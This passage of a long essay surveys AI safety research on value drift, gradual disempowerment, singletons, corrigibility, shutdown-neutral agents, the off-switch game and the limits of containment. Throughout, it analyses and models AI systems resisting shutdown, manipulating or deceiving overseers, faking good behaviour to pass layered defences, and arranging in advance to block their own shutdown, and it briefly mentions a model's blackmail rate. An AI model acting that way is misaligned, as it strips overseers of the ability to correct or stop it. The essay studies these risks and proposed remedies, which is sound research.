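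Ellen expects extinction within at most a few hundred years of the first fully autonomous AI. This estimate rests partly on the long-running growth in energy use, which at about 3% a year would produce enough waste heat to melt lead at the Earth's surface in less than 400 years. But that growth would also ruin a civilisation without AI, so it isn't evidence about drifting values. One reader of the post had the opposite intuition, that selection inside a careful superintelligence would be too weak to measure before the sun explodes. Without measured rates, nobody can narrow the range between centuries and billions of years.

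Another reader suggested a way to limit drift even if it is inevitable. An aligned AI that expected its values to decay could shut itself down on a schedule and let people start a fresh copy of the original, so that changes didn't build up from one run to the next. This would work only as long as the original stayed intact and people could still start new copies.

### Keeping an exact copy

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the main case that values can stay fixed. They argue that advanced AI could allow "lock-in", where an institution keeps the same values for an extremely long time. Human institutions change partly because their members die and are replaced by people who want slightly different things. A digital system could store complex values in full, use error correction to keep the record accurate, and hold copies in many places so that no local disaster would destroy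 them all. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent agents could then end the lock-in.

Error correction can greatly reduce the chance that a record of the AI's goals changes. Suppose each copying of the record has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing an error. After a million successive copyings, the chance that the record is unchanged is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If the AI instead keeps three copies, and after every round overwrites any copy that disagrees with the other two, the record goes wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same round. The chance of that is about 3 × (1/1,000,000)², or three in a trillion. After a million rounds, the chance that the record is unchanged is 99.9997%.

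| Rounds of copying | One copy | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of five, with a rare shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9997% | practically 100% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | practically zero | 99.7% | 99.999999% | 37% |
| 1 trillion | practically zero | 5% | 99.999% | practically zero |

The last column adds a one-in-a-billion chance per round of an event that corrupts all five copies at once, such as a successful cyberattack or a fault in the comparison software. This risk soon outweighs every other source of error, and adding more copies of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Designers would have to make the copies less likely to fail together by storing them on different hardware in different places and checking them with separately written programs.

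Majority voting also needs fairly reliable copies. If each is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, but if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an essay on the errors an artificial mind might make, applies the more general result that if the parts of a computer err less often than some threshold, a moderate amount of extra work reduces the overall error rate to almost zero. Human thinking errs more often than that in many areas, but an AI that designed itself could get below the threshold whenever it wanted to.

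The question of what it wants remains, and the essay adds a second caveat, that "error" is a fuzzy concept for humanlike thought. An error in a stored file is any difference from the original, but a new judgement about how to treat people has no original to compare it with. Ellen gives much the same answer to the reader who expected a superintelligence to be very good at minimising its errors. Checking code against a copy can reveal a flipped bit, but not that correctly copied code will do harm in a situation nobody has met before.

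### The same goal in a changed world

The agent trained on CoinRun is a small example. Its internal numbers did not change when the researchers moved the coin, but it no longer did what they wanted. The effect of a law can also change while its wording stays the same. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, and courts now forbid punishments that its framers accepted.

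Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that a successful value system changes the world, and so undermines the assumptions behind its own concepts. Its example is liberty in America, which it describes as a clear idea in the 18th century and an ambiguous one now, partly because of its success. A superintelligence would change the world faster. If its makers had told it to respect human consent, it might soon have to deal with people who had merged with software or made ten copies of themselves, and its instructions wouldn't settle whose consent counted.

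One partial solution is to store the interpreter along with the text. The AI could keep a working copy of its original self and ask it, or people, about each new case. The answers would at least come from the same source every time. They might still be bad, since after a thousand years the original could understand far too little about the cases to judge them well.

Some change is also desirable. If a European empire had locked in its values in 1700, slavery might still be legal. A good value system therefore needs some way to change in response to new facts and better arguments, but this also makes drift possible. One of Ellen's readers was unsure what separates drifting values from old principles applied to new knowledge. Error correction doesn't answer that question, which may be the hardest in the dispute.

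An essay in Palladium calls stable values "just impossible", citing a family of results in mathematical logic. The best known is Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system able to do ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. MIRI spent years looking for agent designs that would provably keep their values, and the essay takes the failure of that search as a sign that the obstacle is fundamental.

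The theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, not what it will do. A backup disk can keep its contents for years without any proof that it will. One of the cited results, Löb's theorem, even helps with a problem the essay raises, which is whether two AIs that can read each other's code could be sure of cooperating. The theorem guarantees that two simple programs will both cooperate if each cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will. The logic may well rule out a perfect guarantee of stable values, but safety in the nuclear engineer's sense requires only a low enough chance of failure.

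### When good and bad systems compete

Perfectly stable values don't protect a system from rivals that spread faster. In 2004, Bostrom warned that evolution without central control could remove most of what people value from a civilisation that was still growing richer and more advanced. Agents that spent everything on growth would outcompete those that spent some of their resources on play, art or friendship, even if no agent became cruel.

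Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect a better result, using an idea from the theory of board games. In some games the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Similarly, if people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, the people can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI. Each group can then copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence, so on average the people keep their 99%. They could do better by cooperating to shut it down.

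Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption and says it could fail. It depends on aligned AI being as good at planning as unaligned AI, so it would fail if making AI safe always made it worse at planning. People might also hand their resources to an AI they shouldn't trust, or care too little about the distant future to compete for it. An AI that defers to its owner's mistaken judgements would lose to one that has no owner. Some strategies are also unavailable to anyone who cares about human life. For example, an AI that doesn't need air can threaten to poison the atmosphere, but an AI that wants people to survive can't credibly make the same threat.

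Carl Shulman has made a related argument about the very long run. He imagines two civilisations that colonise space with self-replicating probes. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand. The Locusts gain little by devoting no resources to happiness, because the Eudaimonians can behave exactly like them until there is almost nothing left to claim, and only then start on the happy lives. Until then, the Eudaimonians' one extra burden is carrying the instructions for what to do at the end, which might take up a billionth of a probe's data.

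Suppose this slows the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians are 0.01 light-years behind, or less than four light-days. Because the universe is expanding, all but a finite region is permanently out of reach, so the gap can't keep growing until it becomes decisive, as it eventually would in an infinite universe without expansion. The same reasoning applied to yearly risks, where survival depended on whether their sum stayed finite.

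The Eudaimonians would need extraordinary patience, which is probably easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. They might also have to defend what they had settled, and if their neighbours never stopped attacking, there might never be a time for happy lives. Shulman thinks the distances between stars would make defence manageable.

Shulman's argument faces a bigger difficulty on Earth. An AI can wait until the competition is over to create happy lives, but it has to support people who are already alive while it competes. Feeding eight billion people and waiting for their decisions would take resources and time throughout the competition. So the argument is strong for values that an AI can postpone acting on, but much weaker for human survival and control during the first few centuries, when most of the danger may lie.

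### Losing influence while every AI does as asked

The dangers discussed so far come from systems with the wrong goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if each AI did what its user asked.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot function without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictator has to worry that the soldiers will refuse an order.

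If AI does all of this work more cheaply, people are no longer needed for it and lose much of their bargaining power. This can happen without any AI seizing power. A company replaces its staff because its rivals have, a ministry automates its offices to save money, and an army automates because a neighbouring army did. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

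At first people might not notice that they were losing influence, because they could be getting richer. If their total income doubled while the economy grew a thousandfold, their share would fall from 100% to 0.2%, and they would have very little say in what the other 99.8% was used for. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

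The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make citizens depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them for anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect other remedies to create similar problems elsewhere. For example, a government with the power to protect human culture from AI could also decide what its citizens read.

The oil comparison is suggestive, but it has exceptions. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlive some of the conditions that produced them, at least for decades. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the police, so their case doesn't show what would happen if the state no longer needed them to.

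Another reply is that truly aligned AI would warn people where things were heading. That depends on the kind of alignment. Kulveit and colleagues mean systems that follow their instructions locally, which is close to what Pachocki calls goal alignment. A superintelligence that also cared about people's lasting influence could help them coordinate and refuse to help undermine elections. But competition would remain, so an AI adviser might tell a company's owner that keeping human managers is better for democracy, and the owner might agree but be unable to afford it.

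*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption fits the recent record well over a few years, but it is much bolder over several decades, because a slow process gives voters, unions and governments time to react, and a financial crash or a war could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would react in time, since the companies that gained from the change would be using their wealth to shape policy and opinion. They want researchers to start measuring the trend, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They concede that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

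### What a singleton would cost

These competitive pressures all come from having many independent powers, so one remedy is to have a single power. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems that may be insoluble while many agencies act independently at the top level. It might be a superintelligence, a dictator or a democratic world government, as long as nobody could successfully challenge it. It could ban unlicensed copying of AI, tax the fastest growers and reserve land for people, and no rival would gain by refusing to comply.

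The Palladium essay argues that any singleton would be unlikely to hold together. Armies, spy agencies and industries within one state compete for resources even when they agree on ultimate values, and the essay predicts that the parts of a superintelligence would do the same. Its data centres in the eastern and western United States, for example, might end up in armed conflict. With no outside enemy to unite them, the factions would fight over control.

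This describes human governments well, since their members start with their own ambitions. Exact copies of one AI would start with the same goal, but they could still come to disagree about how to achieve it, because they would do different work and learn different things. Comparing their stored goals bit by bit wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Internal conflict is therefore a real risk for a singleton, but the essay's evidence comes almost entirely from humans and doesn't show that conflict is certain.

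A singleton that did hold together might be worse. Bostrom notes that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and the error correction that preserves good values for a billion years would preserve bad ones equally well. As an invented example, suppose a singleton has an 80% chance of having good values, which then last for ever, while a world of many powers has a 95% chance of starting well but then a 0.1% chance each year of going irreversibly wrong. The world of many powers is more likely to be going well for about the first 170 years, and the singleton is more likely to be after that. People who agree about the risks can therefore disagree about the remedy, partly because some are looking further ahead than others.

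The calculation also leaves out who would choose the singleton's values. Whoever did so would have more power than anyone in history, and everyone else would have good reason to stop them. In the race model, teams cut safety further the more they mind losing, and few losses could matter more to them than this one. Trying to build a singleton could therefore cause the careless race that the singleton was supposed to prevent.

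A more limited authority might prevent only the worst kinds of selection, such as AI that copies itself without permission, and leave everything else to many independent governments and companies. This would give less protection against slow drift, but people outside the authority could notice its mistakes and resist them. Even this authority would need to be able to inspect every large data centre in the world.

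## Designing agents that accept correction

An inspector who finds a dangerous AI system in a data centre can do little about it if the system prevents people from changing it or switching it off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and doesn't undermine the people correcting it. In the earlier inequality, an agent resists shutdown when p × V is greater than c + w. Some designers try to raise w, the weight the agent gives to obeying. Others try to make V irrelevant, or to build a system with no goals to protect.

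### What corrigibility requires

Nate Soares and colleagues brought the term into AI research in *Corrigibility* (2015). As Thorstad summarises their four requirements, a corrigible agent:

- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

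Accepting correction requires more of an agent than complying when someone tries to shut it down. An agent that only tolerates shutdown might notice that the wire to its off switch had corroded and not report it, or might write a helper program that has no off switch.

A machine that does nothing can't resist correction, so the hard part is designing an agent that accepts correction and is still useful. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent must not try to cause the press because one that expected to do better switched off would press the button itself and never get any work done. Thorstad drops this requirement, and would welcome an agent that encouraged people to shut it down when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

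### Thornley's theorem

In 2024 Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence their own shutdown. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. Thorstad lists six assumptions:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
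3. It likes a higher chance of getting what it prefers.
4. It doesn't mind shifts of probability between outcomes it is indifferent between.
5. It plans by predicting what it will choose later and working backwards.
6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

An agent like this reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers the future it expects without a press, and reliably presses the button if it prefers the other future, however slight the preference. Suppose the agent values continuing to run at 10.01 and shutdown at 10, and can cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. The expected value is 10.005 if it leaves the button alone and 10.009 if it interferes, so it interferes.

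*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) points to two further theorems, one by Soares and colleagues, which imply that agents will rarely value the shorter and longer futures exactly equally, even if that is what the designer wants. If an agent can rank every pair of futures and values these two equally, any small improvement to the longer one will make it prefer to stay on.

Assumption 6 is the most questionable because it sets w to zero. Thornley defends it by arguing that a reliable dislike of resisting shutdown would be hard to train, since what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it manipulates its user into keeping it on, but not if the user keeps it on because they are happy with its work. Teaching this distinction is difficult, but people teach each other such distinctions all the time, and language models have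 learned many of them from us.

### A request to shut down is evidence

Thorstad's main reply is that the theorem leaves out how a request can change an agent's preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but it drops the thing when he tells it to. Its preference changes once it hears the command. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks.

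One reason for an agent to accept a shutdown request is that the request carries information about whether carrying on is dangerous. Suppose an agent estimates a 1% chance that carrying on will cause a disaster. It values a disaster at −500 and a good result at +10, so carrying on is worth 4.9 on average. Then its operators ask it to stop. If they would ask in 90% of disasters but in only 5% of harmless cases, the chance of disaster is now about 15%, and carrying on is worth about −68. Shutting down now serves the agent's goals better, although those goals haven't changed and give no value to the shutdown button itself.

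An agent that cares about people's wishes has a second reason to stop when asked, because it considers disobeying a request worse than carrying on when nobody has objected. Such an agent violates assumption 6 as soon as someone asks it to stop.

Both reasons depend on what the agent already believes and cares about. If the agent in the example had initially put the chance of disaster at one in a million, the same request would raise its estimate to only about 18 in a million, and it would carry on. An agent that cares only about paperclips would learn from the request only that people are about to interfere. Thorstad again replies that anyone who expects agents like these has to argue for that assumption. This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but safety still depends on getting what the agent cares about, and its humility, right before an emergency.

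### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, turns the point about information into a design. The robot's goal is to satisfy its human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the action goes ahead only when it is good. So the robot has an incentive to leave the human a working off switch.

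If the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, they will block some good actions and allow some bad ones, so deferring is worth 6(1 − q) − 8q, or 6 − 14q. That is better than switching off as long as q is below about 0.43, so a robot this unsure should defer even to a rather poor judge.

The result changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is best if the human errs less than |
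|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

A robot that is certain has no reason to defer, and any chance of human error gives it a reason not to. This is a serious weakness if the robot is a superintelligence, which might learn so much about people that it rarely expected to gain anything from asking them. Little would be lost in this game if its confidence were justified, but unjustified confidence is dangerous. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure in cases where it is right only 90% of the time, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot acts, which has a true expected value of 7, although deferring would have been worth about 8.5.

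Clark argues that an agent with a settled goal gains from weakening human control. He accepts that the incentive reverses for an agent that is truly uncertain about its goal, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and people judge reasonably well.

In *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth gives two more reasons to doubt that this design guarantees deference. First, the agent might not value learning. An agent that maximises expected value and updates its beliefs in the standard way never expects free information to leave it worse off, but agents that choose differently, for instance by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, can rationally turn it down. Second, an agent that does value learning may not be certain that it would learn what people actually prefer. A tired operator who approves everything reveals very little. Worse, if the designers gave the agent a mistaken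 theory of how human choices reflect human wishes, it could become more confident and more wrong with every observation. Neth's objections show that deference depends on several assumptions that somebody has to build into the agent, but they don't show that the design must fail.

### Preferences between futures of equal length

Thornley's own solution doesn't need the agent to care about people. It would train agents to have preferences between two futures only if shutdown comes after the same length of time in both. The agent may prefer making ten paperclips before an early shutdown to making nine in the same time. But it has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, however many paperclips it makes in either case. By Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it picks between them at random.

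Thornley gives an everyday example of such preferences. Someone at an ice cream shop might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores for the three flavours fits these choices, but there is nothing strange about them. The theorems about knife edges don't apply to such an agent, because they assume that it can rank everything. Clark concedes that his argument doesn't cover such an agent either.

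One worry is that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that every real-world action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so the agent compares actions separately for each possible length of life. Thornley also assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally wouldn't bribe the shopkeeper to bias it.

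In Thornley's worked example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow a shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it:

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser chooses by the last column and resists. Thornley's agent ignores the chances and compares the other columns. Allowing shutdown is better whether it comes early or late, so the agent allows it. The main attraction is that this holds even though the agent's goal is completely misaligned. Thornley calls the property neutrality, and describes such agents as behaving roughly as you would if you were certain that nothing you did could change your chance of dying at any moment. They would still invest for the future. A trash-collecting robot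 would also still wait for a gap in the traffic, because "shutdown" here means receiving a particular signal, so a collision doesn't count as shutdown.

### What happened in training

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to behave this way. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can step on a button that postpones its shutdown. It plays the same grid 32 times with no memory of earlier rounds, and its reward shrinks when it keeps choosing the same length of life. If there are two lengths and it chose the long one in each of the first ten rounds, a long life in round 11 earns 59% of the usual reward and a short one earns 169%. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose at random. The reward also counts coins as a share of the most the agent could have collected in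 the time it had, so a long life has no built-in advantage.

The method worked well on 200 test grids with layouts new to the agents. The researchers measured randomness on a scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (a fifty-fifty split). Their agents scored about 0.75, or a split of roughly 79 to 21, while ordinary agents scored 0. Their agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for each length than ordinary agents did, 74% against 64–67%. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that acting at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

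The first results with language models looked nearly perfect, but part of the effect came from the order in which the options appeared. An October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports the results of rerunning the experiments with larger models. The most important test checks whether a model will accept a worse result to make a later shutdown more likely. In one example, a model is writing a legal brief and faces a 65% chance of an early shutdown. It can spend time on a script that cuts this to 25%, but the brief will then be two points worse whenever shutdown comes. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a maximiser writes it but a neutral agent doesn't.

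| Model | Paid to influence shutdown after ordinary training | After the new training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

These models are still far from neutral, since all of them pay most of the time in the main test, but the direction of change is encouraging. They were trained only on choices between fixed lengths of life, and the effect carried over to choices about probabilities, as Thornley's theory predicts. Extra randomness alone can't explain the effect, because two of the models paid less than 50% of the time when the gain was small. The models still took the action at least 95% of the time when it improved their work at no cost.

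The tests were multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, though, and a model that gives the neutral answer there may not behave neutrally with real tools. The models were also sensitive to the size of the gain, whereas a truly neutral agent would give up nothing for a gain of any size. That sensitivity is a bad sign for more capable systems, which will often have more to gain.

### The price of neutrality

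Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off with the money. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that pressing the button would give it more time to do good work.

Thornley anticipated this objection. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail. The neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality, but Thorstad's real complaint is that the agent would be less useful to us, and a rational agent can still do its work badly.

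Suppose the best short route on a grid collects 2 coins and the best long route collects 4. An ordinary agent always takes the long route. An agent that splits its choices evenly collects 3 on average, a loss of 25%. If the long route collects 1,000 coins instead, the second agent averages 501. As Thorstad says, the number of coins lost can grow without limit, though with only two route lengths it can't exceed half of what the ordinary agent would collect. The loss can be much worse outside the grid, where the agent never chooses at random but ignores its effect on its own shutdown.

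In an example from Thornley, an agent that makes money for its user can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it earns the money legally, it has a 99% chance of staying in service and earning $100 more. If it steals, that chance is 1%. Stealing earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent steals. On average this earns the user about $3 instead of $100.

His reply is that people can switch off the thief and retrain it to dislike breaking the law, as many times as necessary, because it won't resist. Developers would need to get only neutrality right at the first attempt and could fix everything else later, which would be much better than having to get everything right at once. This assumes that people notice each fault before a reckless act does irreversible harm.

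### A system that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues would avoid the problem by not building an agent. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One proposes theories that explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers. A prediction can still influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote, so the researchers would ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect.

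They also claim that extra computing power would make this system safer, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. If that is right, it reverses the usual worry that danger grows with capability.

The Scientist AI is designed not to act, so it can suggest an experiment but not book the laboratory. Some users would accept that limit, but anyone who wanted an agent could build one by repeatedly asking the system which step was most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. The person or program asking would supply the goal that the system lacks. The safety of the Scientist AI therefore doesn't extend to everything people might build with it.

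Bengio and colleagues expect others to build agents anyway. They suggest using their system as a guardrail that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The limit would have to depend on how many actions the agent takes. If the guardrail allows risks of up to one in a million, an agent that takes ten million actions a year, each just under that limit, will cause about ten harmful events a year.

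### Indifference to existing

*Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) proposes removing an agent's interest in its own survival. Mao models the idea on descriptions of people who have given up on their own future, but leaves out the suffering. He contrasts this agent with a corrigible one, which he says still wants to survive but defers to people.

An agent is existentially indifferent if it places no extra value on its own existence beyond the effect on its goal. Formally, if two states of the world differ only in whether the agent is running, the difference in how much it values them exactly equals the difference in how well its goal is met.

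The argument from instrumental goals never assumed such a bonus. The chess robot satisfies Mao's definition, yet it resists shutdown because it can't win games while it is off. Mao sees that survival can still matter as a means, and says that indifference leaves an agent with little reason to continue only if its contribution is uncertain or replaceable. He also proposes a constraint that stops the agent from treating its own existence as something it can change when it plans. That constraint would do most to prevent resistance to shutdown, but it has drawbacks. For example, an agent that can't take its own shutdown into account can't leave notes for whoever takes over.

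The evidence so far is about what models write. Mao scored 600 pieces of text from six versions of language models, and found that training one model on 500 artificial examples moved all five measures of its language in the intended direction. A model could write calmly about its own end and still act to prevent it. Mao considers this possibility dangerous, because a model that had learned only to hide its wish to continue would become harder to manage as it grew more capable. Mao also accepts that an agent indifferent to its own survival could still deceive people to achieve its goal.

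### Care and character

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep AI submissive wouldn't work once it was much smarter than people. He proposed giving it something like maternal instincts instead. He said the only case we know of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

The comparison is good evidence that a powerful mind can put a helpless one first, but weaker evidence that the helpless one can control it. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but the baby doesn't decide where the family lives, and no mother would let her toddler switch her off. Like the medical AI's concern for its patients, such care raises w only if it includes respect for our decisions, as a good parent's care does once the children have grown up. Hinton's proposal may therefore produce an AI that is benevolent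 but not corrigible. Developers would also have to instil this care deliberately, because kin selection, which favours maternal care in animals, wouldn't favour a machine's care for people.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that if an AI optimises hard for long-term goals that are even slightly wrong, the result could be a world with almost nothing of value in it. He therefore argues that developers should try to build an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to go rogue, such as a chance to disable its monitoring, rather than one that people could trust to run the universe.

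A flaw in what an AI refuses to do is less dangerous than a flaw in its goals. An AI that maximises reported happiness will seek out ways to raise the reports without making anyone happier. An AI that refuses to tamper, but has a slightly odd idea of what counts as tampering, does harm only if it meets a case it misjudges. Carlsmith compares this to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes no person would make but is still reliable enough for many real uses. An AI's motives could likewise be quite alien, provided that they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

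Carlsmith is frank about the gaps. An AI that also has long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful plan that its rules don't forbid. Its good behaviour might be an act. Above all, as *Giving AIs safe motivations*, his earlier essay, puts it, nobody can directly and safely test whether the motivations are right. A real test would give the AI a real chance to take over. Developers therefore need behaviour learned in harmless situations to carry over to catastrophic ones at the first attempt. Carlsmith breaks the work into four steps:

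1. Make the AI follow instructions reliably in the situations developers can test.
2. Prevent it from faking good behaviour.
3. Learn to predict how its behaviour will carry over to new situations.
4. Write good instructions.

He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in systems smarter than people. He wants developers to use early systems to get out of that position quickly.

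Claude's blackmail rate fell most when training examples included ethical reasons, which suggests that developers can shape a model's character to some extent. Those results come from systems that people can still retrain.

### More capability, self-modification and competition

Greater capability weakens each of these designs in a different way. The robot in the off-switch game loses its reason to defer as it learns more. An indifferent agent has more reason to stay on once it becomes the best in the world at its job, because it can no longer be replaced. A caring agent that misunderstands what is good for people can impose its mistake more effectively.

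In theory, neutrality should hold up best. Capability normally makes resistance more likely by raising V and lowering c, but a neutral agent gives no weight to p × V, so any c above zero is enough to stop it from resisting. Thornley thinks resistance will almost always use some resources, if only a little time and computing power. One exception is that a paperclip maker might build its factory on top of the off switch because the site was the most convenient, though it would be unlikely to block several switches in different places by accident. Another is that an agent might take its survival as evidence of its own power. If it expects that a late shutdown after successful resistance would mean it can make ten paperclips instead of two, the length-by-length comparison no longer favours allowing shutdown. Thornley expects such an agent to put as few resources as possible into resisting, and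 so to fail.

Self-modification is a harder test for neutrality. An agent with incomplete preferences can lose out through a series of trades, which gives it a reason to change its preferences. Thornley replies that it can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. A subtler problem arises when the agent can arrange in advance to resist shutdown. Suppose it will soon learn whether staying on would be lucrative, and can first build a robot that will prevent its shutdown only if the news is good. Late shutdowns would then be more common in the lucrative case. In Thornley's example, the robot raises the agent's average earnings given a late shutdown from 2.5 to 3.3 and doesn't change its earnings given an early one, so the agent builds it. Without the robot, the same agent would accept shutdown after hearing the news. Thornley hopes that the cost of building such robots will usually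 deter it.

Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement addresses a similar question about new agents, which neutrality leaves open. Exact copies of a neutral agent are neutral too, and an agent that wanted a different kind of helper would have to train one. Thornley points out that a neutral agent won't give up resources to hide what it is doing in order to avoid an early shutdown, so people have a good chance of noticing the training. Hinton's design has an advantage here because a capable machine that cared about people would protect that goal like any other, but it might not let people correct it either. An indifferent agent may accept being switched off if something else can do its job, but it too has strong reason to protect its goal from being rewritten.

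Competition favours the design that gives up the least commercial value. The Scientist AI gives up the most, because companies are selling agents and it isn't one. Its best chance is probably as a component that makes other products safer. Giving an agent a good character may sacrifice almost no commercial value, and may even attract customers, at least until the agent refuses a request. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, neutral agents didn't take noticeably longer to train than ordinary ones. But an ordinary agent might do better work today so that its user renews the contract, while a neutral agent wouldn't make any sacrifice for that. This indifference makes it safe but could reduce its market share, unless its developers train it to value the user's satisfaction for its own sake.

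Developers can combine designs. Thornley presents neutrality as a third line of defence, behind full alignment and a trained dislike of resisting shutdown. If each defence fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail only once in 1,000 times. But if one training run in 20 produces an agent that recognises what its trainers want and fakes all three, the combined defences fail at least 5% of the time. Adding a fourth defence of the same kind won't help unless somebody can catch the agent faking.

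## Whether weaker overseers can supervise a stronger system

To catch an agent that fakes good behaviour, people have to judge work that they may not be able to do themselves. Corrigibility doesn't remove this problem, because the safety of an agent that accepts correction still depends on how well people judge when it needs correcting. Some critics argue that nobody could ever judge a superintelligence reliably. Their arguments contain some real mathematics, but prove less than the critics claim.

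### Containment and the halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes will stop if it finds one and otherwise run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

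Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, apply this result to AI. They call a superintelligence containable if a control program can block it whenever it would harm people and let it act otherwise. They prove that no such control program exists, as follows:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm checker, which can tell whether running any given program will harm people.
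2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful if T finishes.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs for ever.
4. So the checker's verdict on the new program reveals whether T stops.
5. T could be any program, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.
6. So there is no perfect harm checker, and no perfect control program either.

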